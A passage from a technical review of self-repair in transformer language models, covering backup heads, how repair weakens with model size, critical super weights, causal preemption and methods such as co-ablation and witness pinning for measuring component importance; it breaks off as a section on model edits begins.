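A network can also become robust to kinds of damage that were absent from its training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLP layers, one with four layers and one with ten, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The training sequences contained no errors. In tests, the researchers replaced some numbers with zeros or other wrong values, but left the last number before the prediction intact.

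The ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers in the sequence were wrong. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, it did equally well with 90% wrong, and its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. The model was therefore somewhat robust without training on damaged sequences, but that training made it much more robust. Dropout might likewise strengthen self-repair without being necessary for it, but this experiment doesn't test that.

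Damage to the input is a different problem from ablation. When some numbers in a sequence are wrong, every part of the model still works, and the remaining numbers are often enough to reveal the rule. The model only has to rely on those numbers. In the ten-layer model, the vectors at damaged positions influenced the answer more at first, but by the fourth or fifth layer those at intact positions influenced it more. When a researcher ablates a head, the input is intact and all the earlier layers run as usual, but a step of the computation is missing. Extra evidence in the text doesn't help unless another component can carry out that step.

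Garg and Beck also interfered with the attention heads directly, making four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time spread their attention evenly over the text so far. Averaged over layers, accuracy on damaged sequences stayed close to its usual level. This is closer to the ablations in self-repair research, but it doesn't show that later layers changed their output to compensate, since the heads may have been redundant or unnecessary. Both models were trained with 10% dropout, so the results can't show that robustness arises without it.

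Singular learning theory also gives a reason to think that learning might favour solutions that correct their own errors. It is a mathematical account of Bayesian inference for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Bayesian inference weighs each solution together with the settings close to it, so a solution gains weight if small changes to its parameters do little harm.

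Suppose a computer misreads one symbol of a program with a small probability ε each time it reads that symbol. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the program's average squared error grows in proportion to ε². If the program always recovers from a single misreading, the error grows no faster than ε³, which is much smaller when ε is small. The theory's measure of complexity assigns ½ to the fragile symbol and at most ⅓ to the protected one. More generally, it assigns at most 1/(*s* + 2) to a symbol protected against *s* misreadings. Bayesian inference can therefore give a higher probability to a program that corrects errors than to an equally long one that doesn't but fits the data equally well, even if no misreadings ever occur when the program runs.

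Backup heads are a possible example in language models, because they could make small errors in the name-mover heads' weights less harmful. But the argument concerns idealised programs and Bayesian inference, and nobody knows whether gradient descent, which is how language models learn, also favours solutions that tolerate small errors. Even if it does, ablating a whole head is a far larger disturbance than a small change to its weights, so this wouldn't by itself explain why a model can compensate for losing the head.

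## When does self-repair fall short, and does it weaken in larger models?

Self-repair works best for components in the middle and later parts of a model that contribute directly to the answer. In the Pythia family, it is also much weaker in larger models. On the name-prediction task, Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters compensated fully for a moderate ablation, while those with 2.8 billion or more compensated for less than half of it. A few very small ablations ruin a model of any size, because nothing later in the forward pass compensates for them.

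### The first and last layers

In McGrath and colleagues' experiments on Chinchilla, self-repair was limited at both ends of the model. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers have few components after them that could respond. The self-repair formula can also be misleading for early layers. Suppose an early layer adds 0.05 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by 3. The formula then gives a self-repair of −2.95, nearly all of which comes from disruption to later layers, even if those layers have taken over part of the early layer's work.

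Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work. A head can also matter because it supplies information to later heads, as the heads that detect the repeated name do. It is unclear whether the mechanisms Rushing and Nanda found would compensate for the loss of that information.

### The same damage at six sizes

To compare repair across sizes, Gupta and colleagues used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They first ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in each model. The remaining components made up for about 80% of the loss in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. But the amount of damage varied between models, because the ten heads had contributed from 1.3 to 3.7 logits.

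They therefore estimated how much each model would restore if the deficit, the contribution lost by ablating the heads, were exactly 0.5 logits. The smallest model would restore about 0.55 logits, the overcorrection mentioned earlier. The largest would restore about 0.12, so the output would still lose about 0.38. The larger models did the task itself about as well as the smaller ones. All six gave the right name the higher score on at least 99% of prompts, with average margins between 3.95 and 5.05 logits.

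A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The table breaks down the repair by source, in logits. Negative harm means the margin ended up larger than on the clean run.

| Pythia model | Deficit | Suppression released | Other heads | MLP layers and normalisation | Harm | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 108% |
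| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 32% |

Gupta and colleagues give two causes for the decline, the first being that larger models have less suppression for an ablation to remove. On the clean run, the copy-suppression heads reduce the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, a quarter of the lead, but by only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12B model. The team suggests larger models reach the answer more directly and need less correction. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the right name's average lead was highest at the last layer, so there was no earlier overshoot for these heads to correct.

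The second cause is a smaller net response from the other attention heads. This response compensated for most or all of what remained after the release in the three smaller models, but only about a tenth of it in models of 2.8B parameters and above.

The table suggests that the two causes matter at different sizes. Release of suppression is weaker in the other models than in the 410M model, but the 1B and 1.4B models, which released almost no suppression, still restored everything through other heads. Total repair falls sharply between 1.4B and 2.8B, almost entirely because the net response of the other heads drops from 0.75 to 0.09 logits.

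The team counted two copy-suppression heads in every model, which may be too few for a large one. Any repair from copy-suppression heads they missed would be counted under the other heads, so an undercount could change how repair is divided between the two groups but can't explain the fall in total repair.

Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Each size has only one trained model, so a difference between neighbouring sizes could be an accident of a particular training run. All six models were also trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 730 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so the weaker repair in larger models could partly reflect less training relative to their size.

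Results from other model families give mixed support. In four of Meta's open OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of a 0.5-logit deficit that remained after the release also rose with size. However, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, more than twice the share that Pythia-6.9B restored. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the Chinchilla study removed whole layers and tested factual recall, but its result shows that a model of this size can repair most of a loss.

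### Freezing the heads that respond

A small net response could mean that few heads respond, or that many respond and their changes partly cancel. Gupta and colleagues tested how much the responding heads matter by preventing them from responding. They used one set of prompts to pick the smallest group of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response. On the new prompts, they ablated the retrieval heads again, held this group's outputs at the last position to their clean-run values, and let everything later recompute. In a further test, they also froze the copy-suppression heads.

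| Pythia model | Backup heads frozen | Harm with nothing frozen | Harm with backup heads frozen | Harm with both kinds frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing the backup heads increased the harm at every size, so protective responses don't disappear in larger models. In the 12B model, freezing them increased the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. The 12B model's response is spread over 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that such a widespread response may include changes that oppose each other. The frozen heads also affect later components, which contributes to the extra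 harm.

The extra harm doesn't follow a simple trend with size. It was largest in the 2.8B model, at 0.84 logits, and only 0.11 in the 6.9B model. (The 1.4B figures are slightly too low, because freezing the heads also reduced the deficit there by 0.05.)

In the 1B model, one repair can replace another. A single head supplied nearly all of the positive response, and the net response exceeded one logit, but freezing that head added only 0.10 logits of harm. The copy-suppression heads apparently compensated by subtracting less, since freezing them too raised the harm to 0.82 logits, about the whole deficit.

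In the three largest models, freezing both kinds of head raised the harm above the deficit. The ablation must therefore do damage downstream in these models beyond removing the retrieval heads' own contribution, and the responses normally offset some of that damage. So a large model can respond substantially to an ablation and still recover little of its margin.

### Compressed models

Engineers often test compression methods, such as storing weights at lower precision (quantisation) or removing parts of the model (pruning), on a small model first. If small models repair more of the damage, these tests could make a method look safer than it is for larger models.

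Gupta and colleagues tested this by rounding the weights of retrieval heads to 4-bit values. They chose the step size that minimized the rounding error, unlike in the deliberately crude rounding described earlier. For each model, they rounded enough heads to bring the deficit close to 0.5 logits. Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B never reached that level, so the team used the largest deficit for each.

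The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion, where there was almost no repair.

Self-repair depends on the type of damage as well as the size of the model. Pythia-410M fully restored a 0.5-logit deficit after ablation but less than half of a similar deficit after rounding. With cruder rounding of ten heads, only about a third of a much larger deficit reached the output. A repair rate measured with one kind of damage may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another.

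The pruning results are less regular. The team switched off half of all the attention heads, choosing them either at random or through "unlucky" selections. They found the unlucky selections by searching up to 200,000 random ones for those that included the most important retrieval heads. With these, the remaining components repaired part of the loss at every model size, but less in larger models. With random selections, repair stayed around zero and showed no trend with size. Pruning this many heads also removes many that would otherwise compensate, so it damages repair as well as retrieval.

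These tests only simulated compression, and they always kept the copy-suppression heads intact. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether weaker repair explains why practical compression harms some abilities more than others.

### Do models repair the loss of induction heads?

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) ablated the five main induction heads in several models, and the two larger GPT-2 models were hardly affected. This result seems to contradict both the trend with model size and Rushing and Nanda's impression that models do not repair the loss of these heads.

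Each prompt was a string of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can't predict the random tokens, but it can predict the copy by looking back. Wang measured copying ability as the drop in loss from the first half to the second. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. He ablated the heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. He also ablated a larger group of heads around the induction heads, which he had found from the weights alone by measuring how well each head's output lines up with what later heads read.

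| Model | Copying lost without the five heads | Heads in the larger group | Copying lost without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original. GPT-Neo, which Wang also tested, is not in the table because ablating random heads did nearly as much damage there.)

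The figures don't show that larger models generally lose less copying. Pythia-2.8B is bigger than any of the GPT-2 models in the table and still lost 41.3% of its copying. Five heads are also a much smaller share of the 720 in GPT-2 large than of the 144 in GPT-2 small.

They also don't show self-repair, because the loss can stay low even when the right token's logit falls a lot. Suppose ten heads each add 3 logits to the right token, and 50,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. Ablating five of the heads lowers the right token's logit from 30 to 15, but its probability is still 98.5%, and by Wang's measure the model has lost only about 0.1% of its copying ability. There is no self-repair in this example, since the logit falls by exactly what the five heads contributed.

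Plain redundancy could therefore explain the results for GPT-2 medium and large, and Rushing and Nanda's impression could still be right. Wang interprets the pattern as redundancy, but he uses the word broadly to include backup heads and self-repair. The induction heads he ablated are spread over several layers, so later heads could have responded to the ablation. Comparing the surviving heads' outputs with and without the ablation would show whether they did.

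The same question arises for previous-token heads, which supply information that induction heads need. Rushing and Nanda's impression also covered these heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating the main previous-token head reduced copying by only 1.9%, and ablating 24 other heads from the group, with the induction heads left intact, reduced it by 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%. The other heads can evidently make up for the loss of the main one, but the experiment doesn't show whether their behavior changes when it is ablated.

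### Tiny losses that ruin a model

Some parts of a model are so important that later components don't come close to compensating for their loss. The smallest are single weights, called super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) set the known super weights of five models to zero and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. In the smaller OLMo-1B, it rose by a factor of 3,663, and the other three models also collapsed.

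Large weights are not always critical. For five further models, the researchers had no list of known super weights, so they zeroed the largest weights instead. This had no measurable effect. These models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be among the largest weights.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found similar weak points in all 21 models they tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a text, ranked the model's internal values by how much they changed, and set the top ones to zero one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 values, mostly in the final step of an MLP layer, which writes to the residual stream. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, zeroing three values raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400.

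A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had four critical values and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Zeroing any three of them left perplexity below 25, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Some contrast between the full set and smaller ones is expected because the search stops at the first set that does serious damage, but the method doesn't require a contrast this large. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining values partly compensate until the last one is gone. They report perplexity rather than changes in the surviving values, so this could again be redundancy.

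Such parts probably matter in the way early layers do, through their effects on the components that depend on them and not through a direct effect on the output. Earlier research that Subramanian and colleagues cite found that super weights produce a few extremely large activations, which stay almost constant across inputs. If later layers rely on these activations being constant, removing them puts the whole model into a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the activations with their average might do far less harm.

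Removing a single attention head usually has little effect on a model, but heads can also be critical in combination. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's storytelling resemble aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The researchers ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, removed them cumulatively until a classifier judged the text aphasic, and then restored every head that wasn't needed for that result. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts on seven models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Because the search looks for damage that the model can't absorb, it doesn't show how often such damage would occur by chance.

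### How large were the models?

Direct measurements of self-repair cover models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Pythia-12B. Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments stop at 9 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues went up to 72 billion, but measured collapse rather than repair. All of these models are far less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026, for which nobody has published a comparable measurement.

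Extending the Pythia trend to such systems would be a guess. Most of the decline happened between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the 6.9B and 12B models both restored 32% of the loss. Repair could keep weakening in models larger than 12B, or it could already have levelled off.

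## How can a component's importance be measured when others compensate?

The usual way to measure a component's importance is to ablate it and see how much worse the output gets. Self-repair makes this unreliable because other components can compensate for the missing one. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases like this, where removing a cause doesn't remove its effect because a backup produces it instead. In an example by Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

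### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the example with five variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *ST* and *BT* stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, *SH* and *BH* for their rocks hitting the bottle, and *BS* for the bottle shattering. Three rules connect them:

$$SH=ST,\qquad BH=BT\ \text{and not}\ SH,\qquad BS=SH\ \text{or}\ BH$$

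Suzy and Billy both throw, but only Suzy's rock hits the bottle, which shatters. Changing *ST* (Suzy throws) to 0 makes *SH* (Suzy's rock hits) 0. Billy's rock then hits, so *BH* becomes 1 and *BS* (the bottle shatters) stays at 1. By this test, Suzy's throw made no difference.

The standard remedy is to remove Suzy's throw while holding Billy's miss fixed. If *ST* is changed to 0 while *BH* is kept at 0, the bottle stays intact, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause under the same test, because removing it while Suzy's hit is kept at 1 changes nothing.

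Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, adds the rule that variables may be held fixed only at the values they actually had. An earlier definition also allowed scenarios in which Billy never throws. Suzy's throw matters in those scenarios, but by the same reasoning Billy's throw matters when Suzy doesn't throw, so the definition needed further conditions to avoid counting his throw as a cause. Halpern uses the term "witness" for the fixed variables and their values, together with the changed value of the suspected cause.

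In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) identified backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption. He writes that ablating one component at a time finds the primary component and misses only the backup. Gong and colleagues argue that this method underrates both components. The rock example supports them, since removing Suzy's throw alone has no effect. Mueller's claim holds only when repair is partial, so that losing the primary component still changes the output.

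In GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads directly contribute more than four times as much to the margin as the backup heads, yet ablating either group reduces the margin by only about 0.3 logits. Ablation alone would therefore misleadingly suggest that the two groups are equally important and that neither matters much.

### Ablating the primary heads first

Researchers can find a backup by removing the primary component and retesting the rest. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small this way. Gong and colleagues generalized this method into a score they call conditional co-ablation, which measures how much more a component's ablation matters after a chosen set of primary components is removed.

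Suppose a model has a primary head, a perfect backup head and a third head that does nothing for the task. The correct name leads by 2 logits as long as either the primary head or the backup is working.

| Ablated | Right name's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | – |
| Primary head | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 2 | 0 |
| Bystander | 2 | 0 |
| Primary head and backup | 0 | 2 |
| Primary head and bystander | 2 | 0 |

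Ablating any one component alone causes no loss. Once the primary head is ablated, also ablating the backup causes a loss of 2 logits, while ablating the bystander still causes none. Ablating the primary head first therefore distinguishes the backup from the bystander.

In the real method, the score of a component *u*, given a set *S* of primary components, is

$$\text{score}_u=\mathcal{E}(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}})-\mathcal{E}(z_{\emptyset}-z_{\{u\}})$$

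where $z_M$ is the full list of logits when the components in *M* are ablated, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in that list. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the changes across all tokens, weighted by each token's probability on the clean run and averaged over prompts. It ignores an equal shift in every logit, and nobody has to specify the right answer. But it also ignores direction, so a head that starts to push harder against the right answer can score as highly as one that starts to support it.

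Gong and colleagues prove two results about this approach. The first is that no score based only on the intact model can be guaranteed to find a backup. They construct a backup and an irrelevant component that have the same activation, the same gradient (the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in the component), and no effect when ablated alone. Any score calculated from these quantities must rate the two equally. The construction shows only that such cases are possible. The backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute a little on the clean run, which gives ordinary scores some signal to detect.

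The other result is that removing a set of heads changes a candidate head's effect by exactly the sum of the candidate's interactions with that set. For two components, the interaction is the loss from ablating both minus the two separate losses. In the table, it is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 for the primary head and the backup. For a larger group, it is the part of the loss that the smaller groups within it don't account for. A candidate head has seven interactions with a set of three primary heads: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The researcher gets their total without measuring each one, though positive and negative interactions can cancel.

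Scoring every head takes two ablation runs per head, plus two runs that all heads share. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, this took six minutes on one graphics processor.

### How well co-ablation finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well the co-ablation score identifies the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small among 141 candidates. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was 0.941 for co-ablation and 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. The best score based on the intact model, a gradient-based estimate, reached 0.665.

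Measuring each head only after removing the name-mover heads scored 0.758, because heads that were important all along also rank high. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes this advantage. Other comparisons of the model before and after the removal work about as well. A gradient-based version scored 0.938, and the change in each head's direct contribution to the margin scored 0.971. This last measure requires knowing the two names and closely resembles how Wang and colleagues originally identified the backup heads. Comparing the model before and after the removal therefore matters more than the particular score used.

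Because there are only eight backup heads to find, a method can reach 0.941 even if other heads rank near the top of the list. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.557 for co-ablation and 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

The ranking is useful only with the right heads removed. With the matched substitute sets described earlier, it did slightly worse than chance.

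To test whether high-scoring heads carry out the repair, the team repeated their freezing test on the top eight. With the name-mover heads ablated, freezing these eight lowered the margin by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.03 for eight heads chosen only by their importance after the ablation and 0.27, with wide variation, for eight random heads. The 0.90 drop was also larger than the drop from freezing the known backup heads, so some high-scoring heads outside the original list evidently contribute to the repair.

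Another check was less convincing. The team ablated the name-mover heads together with the eight top-scoring heads and compared the result with ablating them together with the known backup heads. The two margins differed by 0.99 logits. With random heads in place of the top-scoring ones, the difference was 1.24, which isn't much worse. (The probabilities of all tokens matched better than with random heads.)

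The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker still. In twelve tests on four kinds of head, the score's ranking agreed with a direct measurement of each head's repair in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Co-ablation is therefore useful for identifying candidates, but confirming them still requires a freezing test. Co-ablation also requires already knowing the primary components, which are difficult to find if self-repair has hidden them.

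### Holding the backups still

Freezing can also reveal the importance of the primary heads. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply the philosophers' remedy to language models. They replace the outputs of a set of heads with their outputs on an altered prompt, and pin some later heads to their clean-run values so that they can't compensate. The pinned heads are the witnesses, and they play the part of Billy's miss. For a set of heads *M* and witnesses *W*, the effect is

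$$\text{effect}_{M;W}=Y(\text{clean})-Y(M\ \text{replaced},\ W\ \text{pinned})$$

where *Y* is the margin between the right and wrong answers.

In GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads score only 0.14 without pinning, while the backup heads as a group score 0.74, even though the name-mover heads contribute the most. With pinning, the name-mover heads rise to 1.16 and the backup heads drop to 0.60.

Pinning too many heads creates a different error. The heads that detect the repeated name in this task work by influencing later heads, so pinning every later head blocks this influence from reaching the output and makes the detecting heads look useless. A researcher who doesn't know the circuit also doesn't know which heads are backups and which normally pass this influence on. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore average the effect over many random choices of witnesses.

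For small systems, software can work out which variables to hold fixed. In the rock example, the method in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds, without being told, that Billy's miss should be held fixed. But that example has five variables, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, not counting the choices of what to hold fixed.

### Learning which sets to test

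*Slaying the Hydra* also introduces a search method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of heads are worth testing. Every head has an adjustable rating, and all ratings start at zero. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to every rating and select the *k* heads with the highest totals. Do this several times to get several sets.
2. Replace each set's outputs with those from altered prompts, and measure how far the margin falls. The researcher can choose to pin some later heads as witnesses.
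3. Use gradients to raise the ratings of heads that make the sets more damaging and lower the others.
4. Once the leading heads stop changing, or after a fixed number of steps, reduce *k* and continue.

For GPT-2 small, the standard sequence of sizes for the sets of heads is 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. A large set can include a primary head and its backups, so removing the set causes damage that single ablations would not reveal. The smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be selected with them. The final ranking sums each head's gradients over the whole search, with limits that stop a few extreme steps from dominating.

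The search's running time depends on the number of steps and sets, not on the number of heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a search took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while testing every head separately took 97 minutes. But in the two smaller models, the search was slower than testing every head.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared the rankings on five tasks in each of three models. Their removal score is high when ablating a few top-ranked heads eliminates most of the margin. With one standard setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 and ranking heads by single replacements averaged 0.64. On a second score, which also penalises damage to other tasks, they averaged 0.48 and 0.47. The gap was larger (0.67 and 0.54) when the team used the best of dozens of settings for each task, but picking the best result afterwards favours the new method.

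The standard settings don't pin any witnesses. Pinning all eligible heads worsened the results in GPT-2 small and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other scores. Starting with large sets and shrinking them helped in all three models. Testing sets serves partly the same purpose as pinning, because a backup can't hide a primary head's importance if the researcher removes both. So the reversed ranking in GPT-2 small is good evidence that pinning can correct for known backups, but pinning all eligible heads isn't a good default for finding unknown ones.

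### Choosing the intervention

Some apparent compensation comes from the ablation itself, so Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions closer to the model's normal operation. They suggest either freezing the normalisation divisors or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Mueller makes an exception for units that are normally at zero.

Freezing the divisors made the backup heads in GPT-2 small easier to find. It raised the co-ablation figure from 0.941 to 0.983, mainly because rescaling had inflated the scores of other heads. Researchers should freeze the divisors to find out what a head contributes, but not to predict the output after deleting it, because freezing removes a real part of the model's response.

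Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, the technique that Wang and colleagues used to map the name-prediction circuit. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a counterpart in the theory of causation, which isolates the influence along one path by fixing everything off the path at its actual value. Path patching avoids disturbing the whole model, but the researcher has to choose the path, and a backup that responds through another route won't show up.

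### Removing a signal and restoring it

Most ablation studies remove a signal from a clean run. The opposite test runs the model on an altered prompt that lacks the information the model needs, then restores one component's output from the clean run. Mueller recommends using both tests because each misses components that the other can detect.

In the example with the perfect backup, removing the backup from the clean run does not change the lead. On an altered prompt where neither the primary head nor the backup carries the right name, the lead is 0, and restoring the backup's clean output raises it to 2. The result is the opposite for two heads that only work together. Removing either one from the clean run eliminates the lead, but restoring only one on the altered prompt does not raise it.

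Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two tests differ by an interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

$$\text{removal effect}=\text{restoration effect}+\text{interaction}$$

$$\text{interaction}=Y_{\text{clean}}-Y_{\text{restored}}-Y_{\text{removed}}+Y_{\text{altered}}$$

For the perfect backup, the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, which exactly cancels its restoration effect of 2. The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where negative interactions lower the removal scores of individual backup heads. Restoration can also understate a head's importance. It gives scores near zero to the heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads depend on other heads being active at the same time.

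The two tests can rank a model's heads very differently. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings on the name-prediction task had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. On a grammar task where the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996.

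This fits a limit that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues derive. The interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how strongly the later layers' response to one change depends on the other. The first two are small when the prompts are similar, so the choice of prompts affects which heads look important, even when the model and the task stay the same. They recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, since a large value means that a component's score depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

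Neither test alone shows who broke the bottle in the rock example. Adding Billy's throw to a case where nobody throws breaks the bottle, so a restoration test would count both him and Suzy as causes. Restoring a component's signal shows that it can produce an effect, but finding out whether it did so also requires holding the other components at their actual values.

### Components that work through others

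A component's direct effect can be measured without an ablation, so this measure seems to avoid the problem of compensation. But it leaves out whatever the component contributes through later ones, which is how early layers mainly contribute.

The signals that early layers write for later ones needn't resemble any output token's direction. An early head that marks a name as repeated may be essential even if its direct effect on the right name is zero. Direct effect can also overstate a component's importance, as when an early component writes in the right token's direction and later layers cancel that contribution.

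One solution is to measure an early component's effect on a later component instead of on the final answer. Mueller did this to study how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list. An earlier study had found a signal in one of the model's attention layers that promotes the next number, but its map of the circuit showed nothing leading to that signal. Mueller measured how earlier components affected the signal's strength and found a chain of steps leading to it. The first layer detects individual numbers, the second detects sequences of numbers, and the third detects increasing sequences.

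This approach can produce far too many results because almost everything in a model influences something. The same search also found signals that respond to citations in square brackets, probably because the test texts contained many of them. Mueller recommends varied texts and separate test data to filter out such accidental findings.

### Can circuit discovery tolerate self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a less serious problem for circuit discovery than it first appears. Mapping a circuit only requires deciding which components belong in it, not measuring each one exactly. Importance is concentrated in a few components, so they can stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. For example, if one head matters a hundred times as much as a typical head and later components make up for 70% of its loss, it still appears thirty times as important.

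The argument depends on repair being partial. Rushing and Nanda note that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts or with certain kinds of ablation. Researchers usually map circuits with such narrow sets. Repair also varies between components, so a head near the cut-off may be wrongly included or excluded. And the argument applies only to primary components, whose effects are large to begin with, not to backups, which may have almost no effect until another component fails.

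Mueller also argues that missing a few components can matter. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation studies would then systematically overlook the more redundant kinds. He adds that measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't solve this, because researchers usually apply a threshold at the end and discard everything below it. He concedes that components with the same function often add to each other's effects, so each can be detected on its own.

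Redundancy can make the circuit ambiguous. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method that goes through the connections between components and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output. If two routes can replace each other, the method can remove either, but once one is gone the other becomes necessary. Small differences in the test data can determine which route stays in the circuit.

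Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but this is weak evidence that the models process them separately. Repeated runs on the same group of words also produced different circuits, and connections that appeared only in one group's circuit also helped with the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study didn't test whether the alternative routes change their behaviour when one is removed, so these results may show redundancy rather than self-repair.

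One recommendation is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable map of what the model needs for the task, but it could discard backups. If two interchangeable routes each appear in fewer than half of the runs, a majority rule removes both.

A circuit's size and its effect can also be poorly related. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the margin on the name-prediction task fell by 3.68 logits. It fell by about one logit more when they ablated only the 26 heads of the known circuit, because the other 118 heads made the result worse when left running without it.

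The right circuit depends on what a researcher wants to do with it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution, which looks for heads that can perform a task while the others are ablated. Matryoshka Attribution's circuits performed the tasks under that condition about as well as JuntaLearner's. But ablating its top-ranked heads did less damage, with an average removal score of 0.55 against JuntaLearner's 0.65, and JuntaLearner scored higher in twelve of the fifteen comparisons. A set of heads can be sufficient for a task and still be a poor choice for disabling it, because heads outside the set may take over.

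## What happens to deliberate edits of a model?

Setting an attention head's output weights to zero permanently deletes the head. This has the same effect on every run as zero-ablating it, so self-repair applies directly to this kind of edit. Based on Gong and colleagues' figures, deleting the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small would leave 89% of the right name's lead in place.

Most edits are less drastic than deleting a component. Engineers also write new facts into a model's weights (knowledge editing), train a model to forget something (unlearning), or add a signal to its residual stream while it generates text (steering). Old behaviour often survives these edits or comes back later. Self-repair is a plausible cause, but the direct evidence for it comes from deletions, compression tests and experiments that shift a few neurons. Its role in knowledge editing and unlearning has still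 only been inferred.

### Three ways an edit can fail

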